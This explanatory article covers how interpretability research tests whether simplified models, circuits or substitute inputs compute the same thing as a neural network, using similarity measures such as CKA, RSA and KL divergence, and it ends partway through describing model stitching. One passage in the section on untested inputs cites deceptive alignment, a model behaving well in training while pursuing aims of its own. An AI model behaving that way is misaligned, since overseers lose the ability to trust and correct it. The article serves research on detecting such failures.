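# When a Simplified Model or Input Computes the Same Thing as the Original

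## What can be the same: outputs, information, intermediate states and causal steps

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Anyone with a copy of the network can list every number and multiplication in it, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that such a description gives a human reader no understanding. So researchers study something simpler in the network's place and apply their conclusions to the network. The conclusions hold only if the simpler substitute computes the same thing as the original, and people mean several different things by "the same".

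### Networks and what researchers put in their place

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them using weights set by training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron, and the units' values for a particular input are the layer's activations. The last layer's list is the output, which gives a probability for each label in an image classifier, or for each possible next word or word fragment in a language model.

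To study a layer, a researcher runs N inputs through the network and records the layer's activations in a table, where each row holds the whole layer's response to one input and each column holds one unit's responses to all N inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls this table the representation. For a thousand images and a layer of 512 units, it is a 1,000 by 512 matrix, and it describes the layer's responses only to the thousand images the researcher chose.

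Researchers can simplify a network, its activations or its input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces some behaviour by itself. A replacement model keeps most of the network but swaps some parts for more readable ones, such as transcoders, which are wide, mostly inactive layers trained to imitate one block of the original. A projection keeps a few directions in the space of activations and drops the rest, for instance to plot a 512-number activation in two dimensions. A shortened input keeps only the part of the text or image that seems to matter and leaves the network unchanged.

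### Five claims of sameness

Take a much smaller machine, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One version uses a loop. For n = 5 it keeps a running total of 1, 3, 6, 10 and finally 15. Another version uses the formula n(n+1)/2: it multiplies 5 by 6 to get 30, halves that and returns 15. Someone who says that the two programs "do the same thing" could be making any of these claims:

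- they give the same outputs on the inputs somebody tested;
- they give the same outputs on a stated wider domain, such as every positive whole number;
- the same information is available at corresponding points inside them;
- they pass through the same intermediate states, up to a named transformation;
- they take the same causal steps, so that changing an intermediate value in one has the same effect as the matching change in the other.

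Agreement on tests is the easiest of these to establish. A program that stores fifteen answers agrees with the loop for n = 1 to 15 but has no answer for 16. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, by the philosopher David Buller, discusses a more misleading case, taken from Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, as if it were copying them, but returns 126 for 6. Its rule is (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, and the product is zero for each of the first five inputs.

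Extending the result beyond the tested inputs requires an argument. For the loop and the formula, the argument is short. If the formula is right for n, adding the next number gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1), which equals (n+1)(n+2)/2, so the formula is right for n+1 too. The domain must still be stated, because for n = −3 an ordinary loop never starts and returns 0, while the formula returns 3. Researchers who compare large networks usually have no such proof and rely on samples.

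Two programs carry the same information if an observer could work out the same facts from their activations. Someone who sees the formula's 30 can tell that n was 5, and so can someone who looks into the loop's memory, where the stopping point is stored. The two programs carry the same information at every moment, yet they take entirely different steps. In networks, researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property from a layer's activations. A positive result shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and add that researchers need to think hard about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

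For intermediate states, suppose another program runs the loop but stores every total doubled, as 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30, and halves the last one. Its states differ from the loop's, but dividing them by two makes them the same. Klabunde and colleagues formally define two representations R and R′ as equivalent with respect to a set of allowed transformations if some φ in the set gives φ(R) = R′. The usual sets contain reorderings of the units, rotations and reflections, uniform rescalings, shifts by a constant, all invertible linear maps, or those maps combined with shifts.

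Which transformations to allow is a matter of judgement, and allowing too many can make the claim empty. Rotation seems harmless when the axes have no meaning of their own, but it matters for word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Allowing every invertible linear map is worse, because when a layer has more units than the sample has inputs, such a map can turn any full-rank representation into any other. Klabunde and colleagues report this objection from Kornblith's group. Similarity scores such as CKA and RSA, which compare how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another, each ignore a particular set of transformations by design.

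Testing causal steps requires an intervention, which means changing a value while the program or network runs and watching what follows. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use for the basic case, an intervention replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant. If we change the loop's third total from 6 to 100, the next total is 104 and the loop returns 109. If we make the matching change in the program with doubled totals, from 12 to 200, the next totals are 208 and 218, and the program also returns 109. We can't run this test on the formula because it has no third total.

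Two programs can share intermediate states without sharing causal steps. Suppose a program runs the whole loop, records 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, ignores them all and returns n(n+1)/2. Its record matches the loop's, but if we overwrite the 6 with 100, the answer is still 15. Observing ordinary runs, however many, would never reveal that the recorded totals have no effect on the answer.

An ablation is an intervention that removes a value from the computation by replacing it with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. These replacements can lead to different conclusions about the same component. For example, if a unit never outputs zero in normal operation, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

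| Compared with the plain loop | Fifteen stored answers | Formula | Doubled totals | Idle totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, n = 1 to 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same outputs, every positive whole n | no | yes | yes | yes |
| n recoverable partway through (n = 1 to 15) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same totals, up to a fixed rescaling | no | no | yes | yes |
| Same causal steps | no | no | yes | no |

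Some of these claims imply others. Two systems that agree on a whole domain also agree on any tests drawn from it. If two systems take the same causal steps throughout a domain, and the output is one of the matched values, then they also have the same outputs and matched intermediate values there, because comparing causal steps includes comparing runs with no intervention. This applies only to the values that the explanation names, and a network may carry much more. States that match up to an invertible transformation contain the same information, since an observer can undo the transformation.

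None of these implications holds in reverse. Matching states at one layer also don't guarantee matching outputs, because later layers may treat those states differently. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs show only that each network keeps enough information at every layer to determine its output.

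### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists ran into this problem when they began writing programs as models of human thought. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) attribute this distinction to Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Zenon Pylyshyn wanted strong equivalence. In *What has language to do with perception?*, Pylyshyn wrote that an explanation "has to do more than predict or duplicate aspects of the phenomenon"; it has to identify the properties of the system that produce the behaviour. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) added that a strongly equivalent model must lay out every basic representational state, with none hidden inside a single step. What counts as a single step depends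 on the machine. On a computer with no instruction for multiplying, 5 × 6 is itself a loop of additions, so the formula no longer looks so different from its rival. Pylyshyn therefore held that the modeller needs independent evidence about which operations are basic, and cannot claim strong equivalence without it.

As Buller spells out the definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between their counterparts. By this standard, Flanagan's rule ending in "+ n" differs from a rule ending in "+ (2n − n)", although both give the same output for every input. The definition doesn't specify how to pair the states. A loop that adds from 5 downwards has the totals 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15, and a list could pair its states one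 by one with those of the upward loop. Whether the two loops then count as the same algorithm depends on which pairings a person accepts, which is the same judgement as choosing the allowed transformations of a representation.

Flanagan thought that strong equivalence is too strict a requirement, and that any functionally equivalent description of the program should count as an explanation. Buller replies that, as hypotheses about the machine, the two rules contradict each other because they predict different intermediate states. Flanagan's view is reasonable for someone who wants only to predict outputs on a domain where the equivalence is certain, but much less reasonable for someone who wants to modify the machine or doubts that the equivalence holds everywhere.

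Simplicity doesn't settle which algorithm is at work either. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, so they were scanning it in memory. But the digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they scanned to the end even after finding it, rather than using the more efficient algorithm of stopping at the match. Psychologists had to infer this from reaction times. Researchers can get much better evidence about neural networks because, as Geiger and colleagues stress, they can measure and change every activation exactly.

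### Measuring how close two outputs or two layers are

Networks rarely agree perfectly, so claims of sameness usually come with a number. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the original and the simpler thing have the same most probable output. It ignores everything below first place. KL divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. If the original gives output c the probability $p_c$ and the simpler model gives it $q_c$, the divergence for that input is

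$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is zero when the lists are identical and grows without limit as the simpler model approaches ruling out something that the original considers likely.

Suppose that for some input the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the simpler model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both rank the same word first, so top-1 agreement is perfect. But the KL divergence is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0, or about 1.57, which is large. If the models choose words at random according to these probabilities, the original picks the second word about half the time and the simpler model picks it one time in a hundred. If the simpler model's probabilities were instead 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, the two models would rank different words first, but the divergence would be only about 0.0002. KL divergence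 also depends on the order of comparison, and swapping the two models in the first example lowers it from 1.57 to about 0.62.

The common measure for activations is reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activations and those predicted by the simpler replacement, summed over inputs and usually divided by the total variance of the true activations. With that division, a perfect copy has an error of 0, and always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The measure weights every direction equally, but later layers may depend on some directions more than others. Suppose a layer has two units with variances of 99 and 1, and the rest of the network reads only the second. A replacement that copies the first unit perfectly and holds the second at its average has an error of only 0.01, even though it loses all the information that the rest of the network uses.

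### Inputs that nobody has tested

Which claim a researcher can support matters most when the purpose is safety. People want explanations mainly for inputs that nobody has run, because the network's behaviour on the others is already known. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing aims of its own. Agreement in outputs on a test set is weakest as evidence about inputs outside that set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree on a sample because the sample is easy, and that they tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data.

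The two ways of adding up show why intermediate steps can matter even when outputs agree. Suppose both programs run on a small chip that stores whole numbers only up to 255 and starts again from 0 when it runs over. They agree for every n from 1 to 15. At n = 16, the loop correctly returns 136, but the formula first has to store 16 × 17 = 272, which the chip keeps as 16, so it returns 8. The loop stays correct up to n = 22. A tester who stopped at 15 would have no warning of the failure from the outputs, but anyone who knew that the formula multiplies before it halves could have predicted that it would first fail at 16.

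## An image classifier whose similarity scores change while its accuracy does not

Dividing the doubled copy's totals by two gives the original loop's totals. For two layers of a neural network, nobody knows in advance which transformation would match them, and the layers may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore often ask the easier question of whether the two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way. For example, both layers might respond similarly to two photographs of cats and very differently to a cat and a lorry. CKA and RSA each reduce this comparison to one number.

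A network's CKA similarity scores can have little to do with how it behaves. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) retrained an image classifier to raise or lower the CKA scores between its layers as they chose, while keeping its accuracy within about half a percentage point of its original value.

### Comparing layers by how they arrange inputs

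Let X and Y be the representations of the same n inputs in two layers. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the two with linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The numerator takes every pair of one unit from X and one unit from Y, multiplies their responses input by input, adds the products up, and squares the result. It also has a second reading. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ is a table of how similar each pair of inputs looks in the first layer, measured by the dot product of their activations, and $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the second layer. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives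 exactly the same numerator. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with other brains and with computer models. It starts from a distance d between the activations for each pair of inputs and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\,d(x_i,x_j),\; d(y_i,y_j)\,\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

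The researcher chooses both the distance and the type of correlation. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version compared two inputs by the Pearson correlation of their activation patterns, and the two tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the entries.

Linear CKA doesn't change if we reorder the units, rotate or reflect the space of activations, multiply all activations by the same positive number, or add the same vector to every row. It does change if we stretch the space in only one direction. Which changes affect an RSA score depends on how we measure the distances between activation patterns and how we correlate those distances. With straight-line distances and Pearson correlation, RSA is unaffected by the same changes as CKA. With Spearman correlation, it is also unaffected by any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. If we compare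 activation patterns by their correlation instead of straight-line distance, even a rotation can change the score, because the correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average.

Older methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) give the same similarity score after any invertible linear map. There is a good argument for this, because the next layer's weights can undo such a map. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible A, leaves the output exactly the same.

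Kornblith and colleagues reply with the earlier objection that a score this tolerant stops distinguishing anything once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. X and Y are then square matrices, and if both have inverses, A = X⁻¹Y turns one into the other. The score must therefore be the same for both, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is a table of random numbers. Some convolutional networks, a common type of image network, have layers with more units than there are training images, so even the whole training set would be too small a sample.

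Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, learns the directions of greatest variation first. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that agree only in these large directions from two that agree only in the smallest ones. This is a good reason to consider scale when studying how networks learn, but a weaker one when studying what a finished network computes, because the next layer may amplify a small direction by any amount. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure, CKA, that ignores only rotations and uniform scaling. It matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks better than the CCA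 methods did.

### Moving one input in a direction that the next layer ignores

Suppose a layer has a single unit, and four inputs give it the values 1, −1, 1 and −1. A copy of the layer has a second unit, which is c for the first input and zero for the other three. The next layer uses only the first unit, so the network's outputs are the same for every c.

After centring, the second unit's values are 0.75c, −0.25c, −0.25c and −0.25c. The sum of squares for the first unit is 4, the sum of squares for the second is 0.75c², and the dot product between them is c. Putting these into the formula gives

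$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16 + c^2}{4\sqrt{16 + 2c^2 + 0.5625c^4}}.$$

The table shows what happens as c grows. The RSA column uses straight-line distances and Pearson correlation.

| c | Linear CKA | RSA | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | none |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | none |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.36 | none |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.12 | none |
| limit | 0.33 | 0 | none |

Davari and colleagues proved a general version of this. Start with a centred representation X. Leave a share ρ of the inputs, the set S, where they are, and move all the others by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

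$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}(X)}, \qquad \text{PR}(X)=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The λs are the variances along the principal components. The participation ratio (PR) is an effective number of dimensions. It is 10 if the activations vary equally in ten directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variance is along one direction.

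The small example fits the formula. CKA ignores a shift of the whole representation, so moving the first input one way gives the same CKA as moving the other three the opposite way. We can therefore treat the first input as the one that stays, so ρ is 1/4 and ρ/(1−ρ) is 1/3. The other two factors are both 1, which makes the limit 1/3.

One outlier lowers CKA much more when there are more inputs. If we have 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 100 and move one input of average length farther and farther away, CKA approaches 10/9,999, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved. The theorem holds for any direction, so if the next layer's weights ignore some direction, we can move the input that way.

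Davari and colleagues also tried less extreme changes. They drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a similar cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, and the cubes remained separate. CKA still fell quickly to below 0.2. So did RBF CKA, a common nonlinear variant, except when they tuned it to respond only to very short distances, a setting that makes it less informative in general.

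CKA isn't obviously wrong here. A large enough push makes the gap between the cubes the main feature of the arrangement, and CKA correctly reflects that change. But the change doesn't mean that a classifier must now treat the points differently, because the same straight boundary can still separate the two groups.

The next test used activations from a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Davari and colleagues fitted flat boundaries between the categories in the last hidden layer, which put about 91% of 10,000 images on the correct side. They then moved the activations for some of the images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, but the same boundaries still classified over 90% of the images correctly in both sets. Moving the activations for just one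 image had a similar effect, but they had to be moved much further.

### Retraining the classifier to draw a carrot

A CKA map is a grid that gives the CKA score for every pair of layers in a network. Researchers have used such maps to compare architectures and to argue, for instance, that the late layers of very large networks all do much the same thing. Davari and colleagues tested whether they could change the map of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier without changing its behaviour. They continued training the network, rewarding it both for keeping its original outputs and for having a CKA map close to a target. Whenever validation accuracy dropped too far, the procedure gave the map less weight.

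The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Making its first and last layers as similar as possible by linear CKA gave an accuracy of 85.4%. Raising the similarity of all layers gave 85.5%, and lowering it gave 85.4%. With RBF CKA, the same three changes gave 85.5%, 85.4% and 84.3%, so lowering all the scores reduced accuracy somewhat more. Using pictures as targets produced similarity maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wider networks, changing the scores erased the block of similar late layers that earlier researchers had tried to explain, again with little or no loss of accuracy.

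Unlike moving points by hand, which leaves everything downstream unchanged, this experiment changed the network's weights. The retrained network may therefore reach similar answers through different steps, in which case CKA should change. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal outputs either, since two networks can each misclassify 14% of the images but not the same ones. The experiment does show that a CKA map and an accuracy figure can vary almost independently. One possible reason is that, in the network with artificially similar layers, a group of images from a single category had moved far from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training procedure wasn't designed to cause this.

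Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit linear CKA or the work that uses it. They add that some of the troublesome changes need not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when a researcher doesn't know or control how a model was produced, such as a pretrained model downloaded from the internet.

Similar changes sometimes occur unintentionally. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nguyen's group that a few dominant inputs caused the blocks of high similarity in large networks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that ordinary training can also produce low scores between linear autoencoders that compute the same function. These are small networks that compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Multiplying the first matrix by an invertible V and the second by V⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged,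 as in the argument for CCA. Under plain gradient descent, the random starting weights largely determine which V the network ends up with.

Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of training runs at each of several sample sizes, and no pair reached a CKA of 0.99. Even in the infinite-data limit, where both runs produce the same reconstructions, none of 500 pairs did. With weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. The theory covers only linear autoencoders, and several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers. But for the autoencoders, whether two runs match by CKA depends on weight decay, even though it has no effect on the final function.

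### High scores for layers that have lost information

CKA scores can also be too high. Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and one left untrained with random weights. Their early layers were quite similar by CKA. But the filters in those layers, which are the small patterns the layers respond to, looked drastically different, and tests with probes showed that the layers' features were not equally useful for classification. One likely reason for the high scores is that early layers, even random ones, partly preserve how the images were already arranged relative to one another as lists of pixels.

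Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a good measure should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest. To test this, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe to tell positive from negative sentences. Their threshold for a noticeable difference was the typical difference between two BERT models that started from different random weights.

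By this standard, CKA didn't detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, detected the deletions when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA detected them when about 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%.

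If Y is X with some principal components deleted, CKA(X, Y) = √(Σ_kept λ² / Σ_all λ²), where λ is the variance of each component. Squaring the variances makes the largest ones dominate. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 50 and fifty directions with variance 1 each. Deleting the fifty small directions removes half of the total variance, so the reconstruction error is 0.5, but CKA is √(2500/2550), or 0.99.

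A fall in a probe's accuracy doesn't prove that BERT was using the deleted directions, so Ding and colleagues also compared whole models. They used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally good on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. For each layer, Ding and colleagues measured how far each copy's activations were from those of the most accurate copy, and checked whether copies with more distant activations were also less accurate. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for weighted CCA, although all three measures were computed only from activations on ordinary examples.

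This is encouraging because similarity scores can sometimes predict differences on untested inputs, but they didn't do so in every test. On a stress test with numbers, the three correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and for image classifiers with corrupted photographs, the correlations for CKA and Procrustes were only 0.04 and 0.06. CKA was slightly better than both of the other measures at tracking how probe accuracy differs between early and late layers of language models, so it wasn't the worst measure overall.

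### A network that looks at one pixel

RSA can give a misleading match even when nothing has been deleted. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained two networks of the same design. The first was trained on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. The second was trained on the same photographs with one coloured pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the category. The second network learned to classify by the pixel alone, so its accuracy was perfect when the pixel was there and close to chance when it wasn't. The first network ignored the pixel and was equally accurate either way.

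Dujmović and colleagues put two categories' pixels close together if the normal network gave those categories similar activations, and far apart if it gave them dissimilar ones. With this placement, the RSA score between the normal network and the pixel-reading network came close to the score between two normally trained networks, as long as the test images included the pixel. The score was much lower when they placed the pixels without regard to the normal network's distances, or in the opposite arrangement. It was also low for all the pixel-reading networks when the test images had no pixel.

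They repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs, again only if the patches were in suitable positions. These patches were artificial, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural images can contain similar coincidences, because real categories come in groups. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses only texture could arrange the categories much like one that uses only shape. Changing the test images exposed such differences in their experiments, and anyone who reports an RSA score can easily run the same check.

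RSA can also fail in the other direction, by giving a low score to two networks that compute the same function. For example, XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One network can compute it with two hidden units, "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", by subtracting the second from the first. Another can use "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and add them. Both are right on all four possible inputs, but the first network gives the same hidden activations to 01 and 10, while the second gives the same activations to 00 and 11. Correlating the six pairwise distances between hidden activations in one network with those in the other gives an RSA score of −0.79.

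*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) gives an example of this kind and notes that it makes the positive scores researchers usually find between XOR networks puzzling. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. The RSA scores depended mostly on the features that accounted for the most variance in the activations, which were not always the features the networks shared.

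Two papers study when this happens. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines linear networks, whose solutions mathematicians can fully describe. In some kinds of solution, the hidden layer can change while the network's function stays fixed, and RSA scores then drift unpredictably. RSA tracks the function reliably only under constraints that allow just one table of similarities, and different constraints can produce different tables for the same function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) finds that symmetries in the inputs have a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Many arrangements of the hidden layer work equally well, and the noise in ordinary training can move a network from one to another.

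The score of −0.79 for the two XOR networks correctly reflects that they pass through different intermediate states. It is wrong only if we use it to judge whether they compute the same function.

### How similar two unrelated layers look

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA between two unrelated layers can be well above zero, so we can't tell whether a CKA of 0.3 is high without knowing the chance score. Over a finite sample of inputs, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other will be a little above or below zero by chance. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances over all pairs of units, and squares can't cancel out. For independent units with variance 1, the expected sum is d₁d₂/(n−1), where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the layers and n is the number of inputs. After CKA's normalisation, the chance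 score grows roughly in proportion to width divided by sample size, so wide models look more alike than narrow ones even if they share nothing.

Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average score when we keep both representations but pair their inputs at random:

$$\text{average chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}(X)\,\text{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}.$$

On 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.10 for two layers that each have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.49 if each has an effective dimension of 500. In the four-input example, both effective dimensions are 1 when c is very large, so the chance score is 1/3, which is the limit in the table. Moving one irrelevant value far enough therefore lowers the CKA of two layers to the level of random pairing, even though both layers lead to identical outputs.

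Deeper models make the problem worse. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of many scores that arise by chance is higher than a typical one, just as the highest of ten dice is usually higher than a single die. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by using random numbers in place of activations, and found that the highest CKA rose as they added layers.

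Their remedy is a permutation test. It works like this:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that the activations for a cat may now sit opposite those for a lorry, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
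4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real score, or zero if s is below τ.

With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. A perfect score is still 1. If the researcher reports the best pair of layers, they must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and find the best pair again each time. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the highest score leaves some of the inflation. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when there is no relationship. This is false for inputs such as several frames of the same video, unless the researcher restricts how they are shuffled.

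### Do large models converge?

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh's group proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is true, an explanation of one model might apply to others, which would help interpretability research. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

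Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 images with captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured neighbour overlap, which compares the ten inputs whose activations are most similar to a given input's in each model and takes the share that the two lists have in common. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the overall geometry or even on the exact distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a stronger claim that implies it.

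*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on how large the similarities are. The paper adds a global measure that ignores these sizes. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that the two models share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model capacity. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links or the distances between neighbours also had to agree. On this view, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

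Shi and colleagues dispute both accounts. The shortest connecting network always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests such links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so You and colleagues' global measure is mostly local. They also found that calibration itself can remove a trend. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be those with the highest real score. In some model families, the chance score also grows faster with model size. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested when the layers were fixed at the middle or end of the network. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

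The neighbour result is not fully reliable either. The original studies limited extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for one family, BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Outliers therefore affected neighbour overlap too, although it is supposed to be robust to them. Each family has only a few model sizes, and a trend across three sizes cannot be statistically convincing.

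The best-supported finding is only that vision models and language models share more neighbours than they would by chance. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the typical overlap was 9% with 256 images, against 4% by chance, and 0.85% with 16,384 images, against 0.06% by chance. More than nine in ten neighbours were therefore different, so the overlap is too small to justify transferring a detailed explanation from one model to another.

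### Using a score as evidence of faithfulness

If part of a model is replaced with something more readable, CKA can be used to compare a hidden layer of the original with the same layer of the new model. A score of exactly 1 means that the two representations match up to a rotation or reflection, a shift and a uniform rescaling. The models' outputs may still differ unless the later layers undo these differences.

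In practice, scores are below 1, where the guarantee quickly disappears. A score of 0.99 is possible even when half the variance is lost. Calibration doesn't help much, because it tests whether two layers are completely unrelated, which no one expects of a replacement designed to imitate the original. Researchers have to measure output faithfulness separately, for instance with KL divergence, and on inputs beyond those used for fitting.

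A low score is a reason to look for the cause rather than to reject the replacement. If leaving out a few extreme inputs restores the score, those inputs caused the drop. If the low score comes from one direction of large variance, the researcher can check the next layer's weights to see whether that direction has any immediate effect. A low score that such checks don't explain away is fair evidence that the intermediate states do not match, though the outputs may still agree.

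CKA and RSA cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness because they only compare activations from ordinary runs. The program that records the loop's totals but never uses them would get a perfect score against the loop. To test whether a difference between two layers matters to the rest of a network, researchers have to feed one layer's activations into the layers that follow the other.

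## A digit classifier that accepts representations of colour and noise

Model stitching joins the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. Two separately trained networks rarely use their units in the same way, so a small trainable layer, the stitch, translates between them. If the joined network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers call the two networks compatible at that layer, and many have concluded that compatible networks have learned similar things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took a network that had only processed patches of plain colour and stitched it into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the joined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy.

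### How to stitch two networks

Take a sender A and a receiver B, usually of the same design.

1. Cut both networks after layer l. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it, and freeze their weights.
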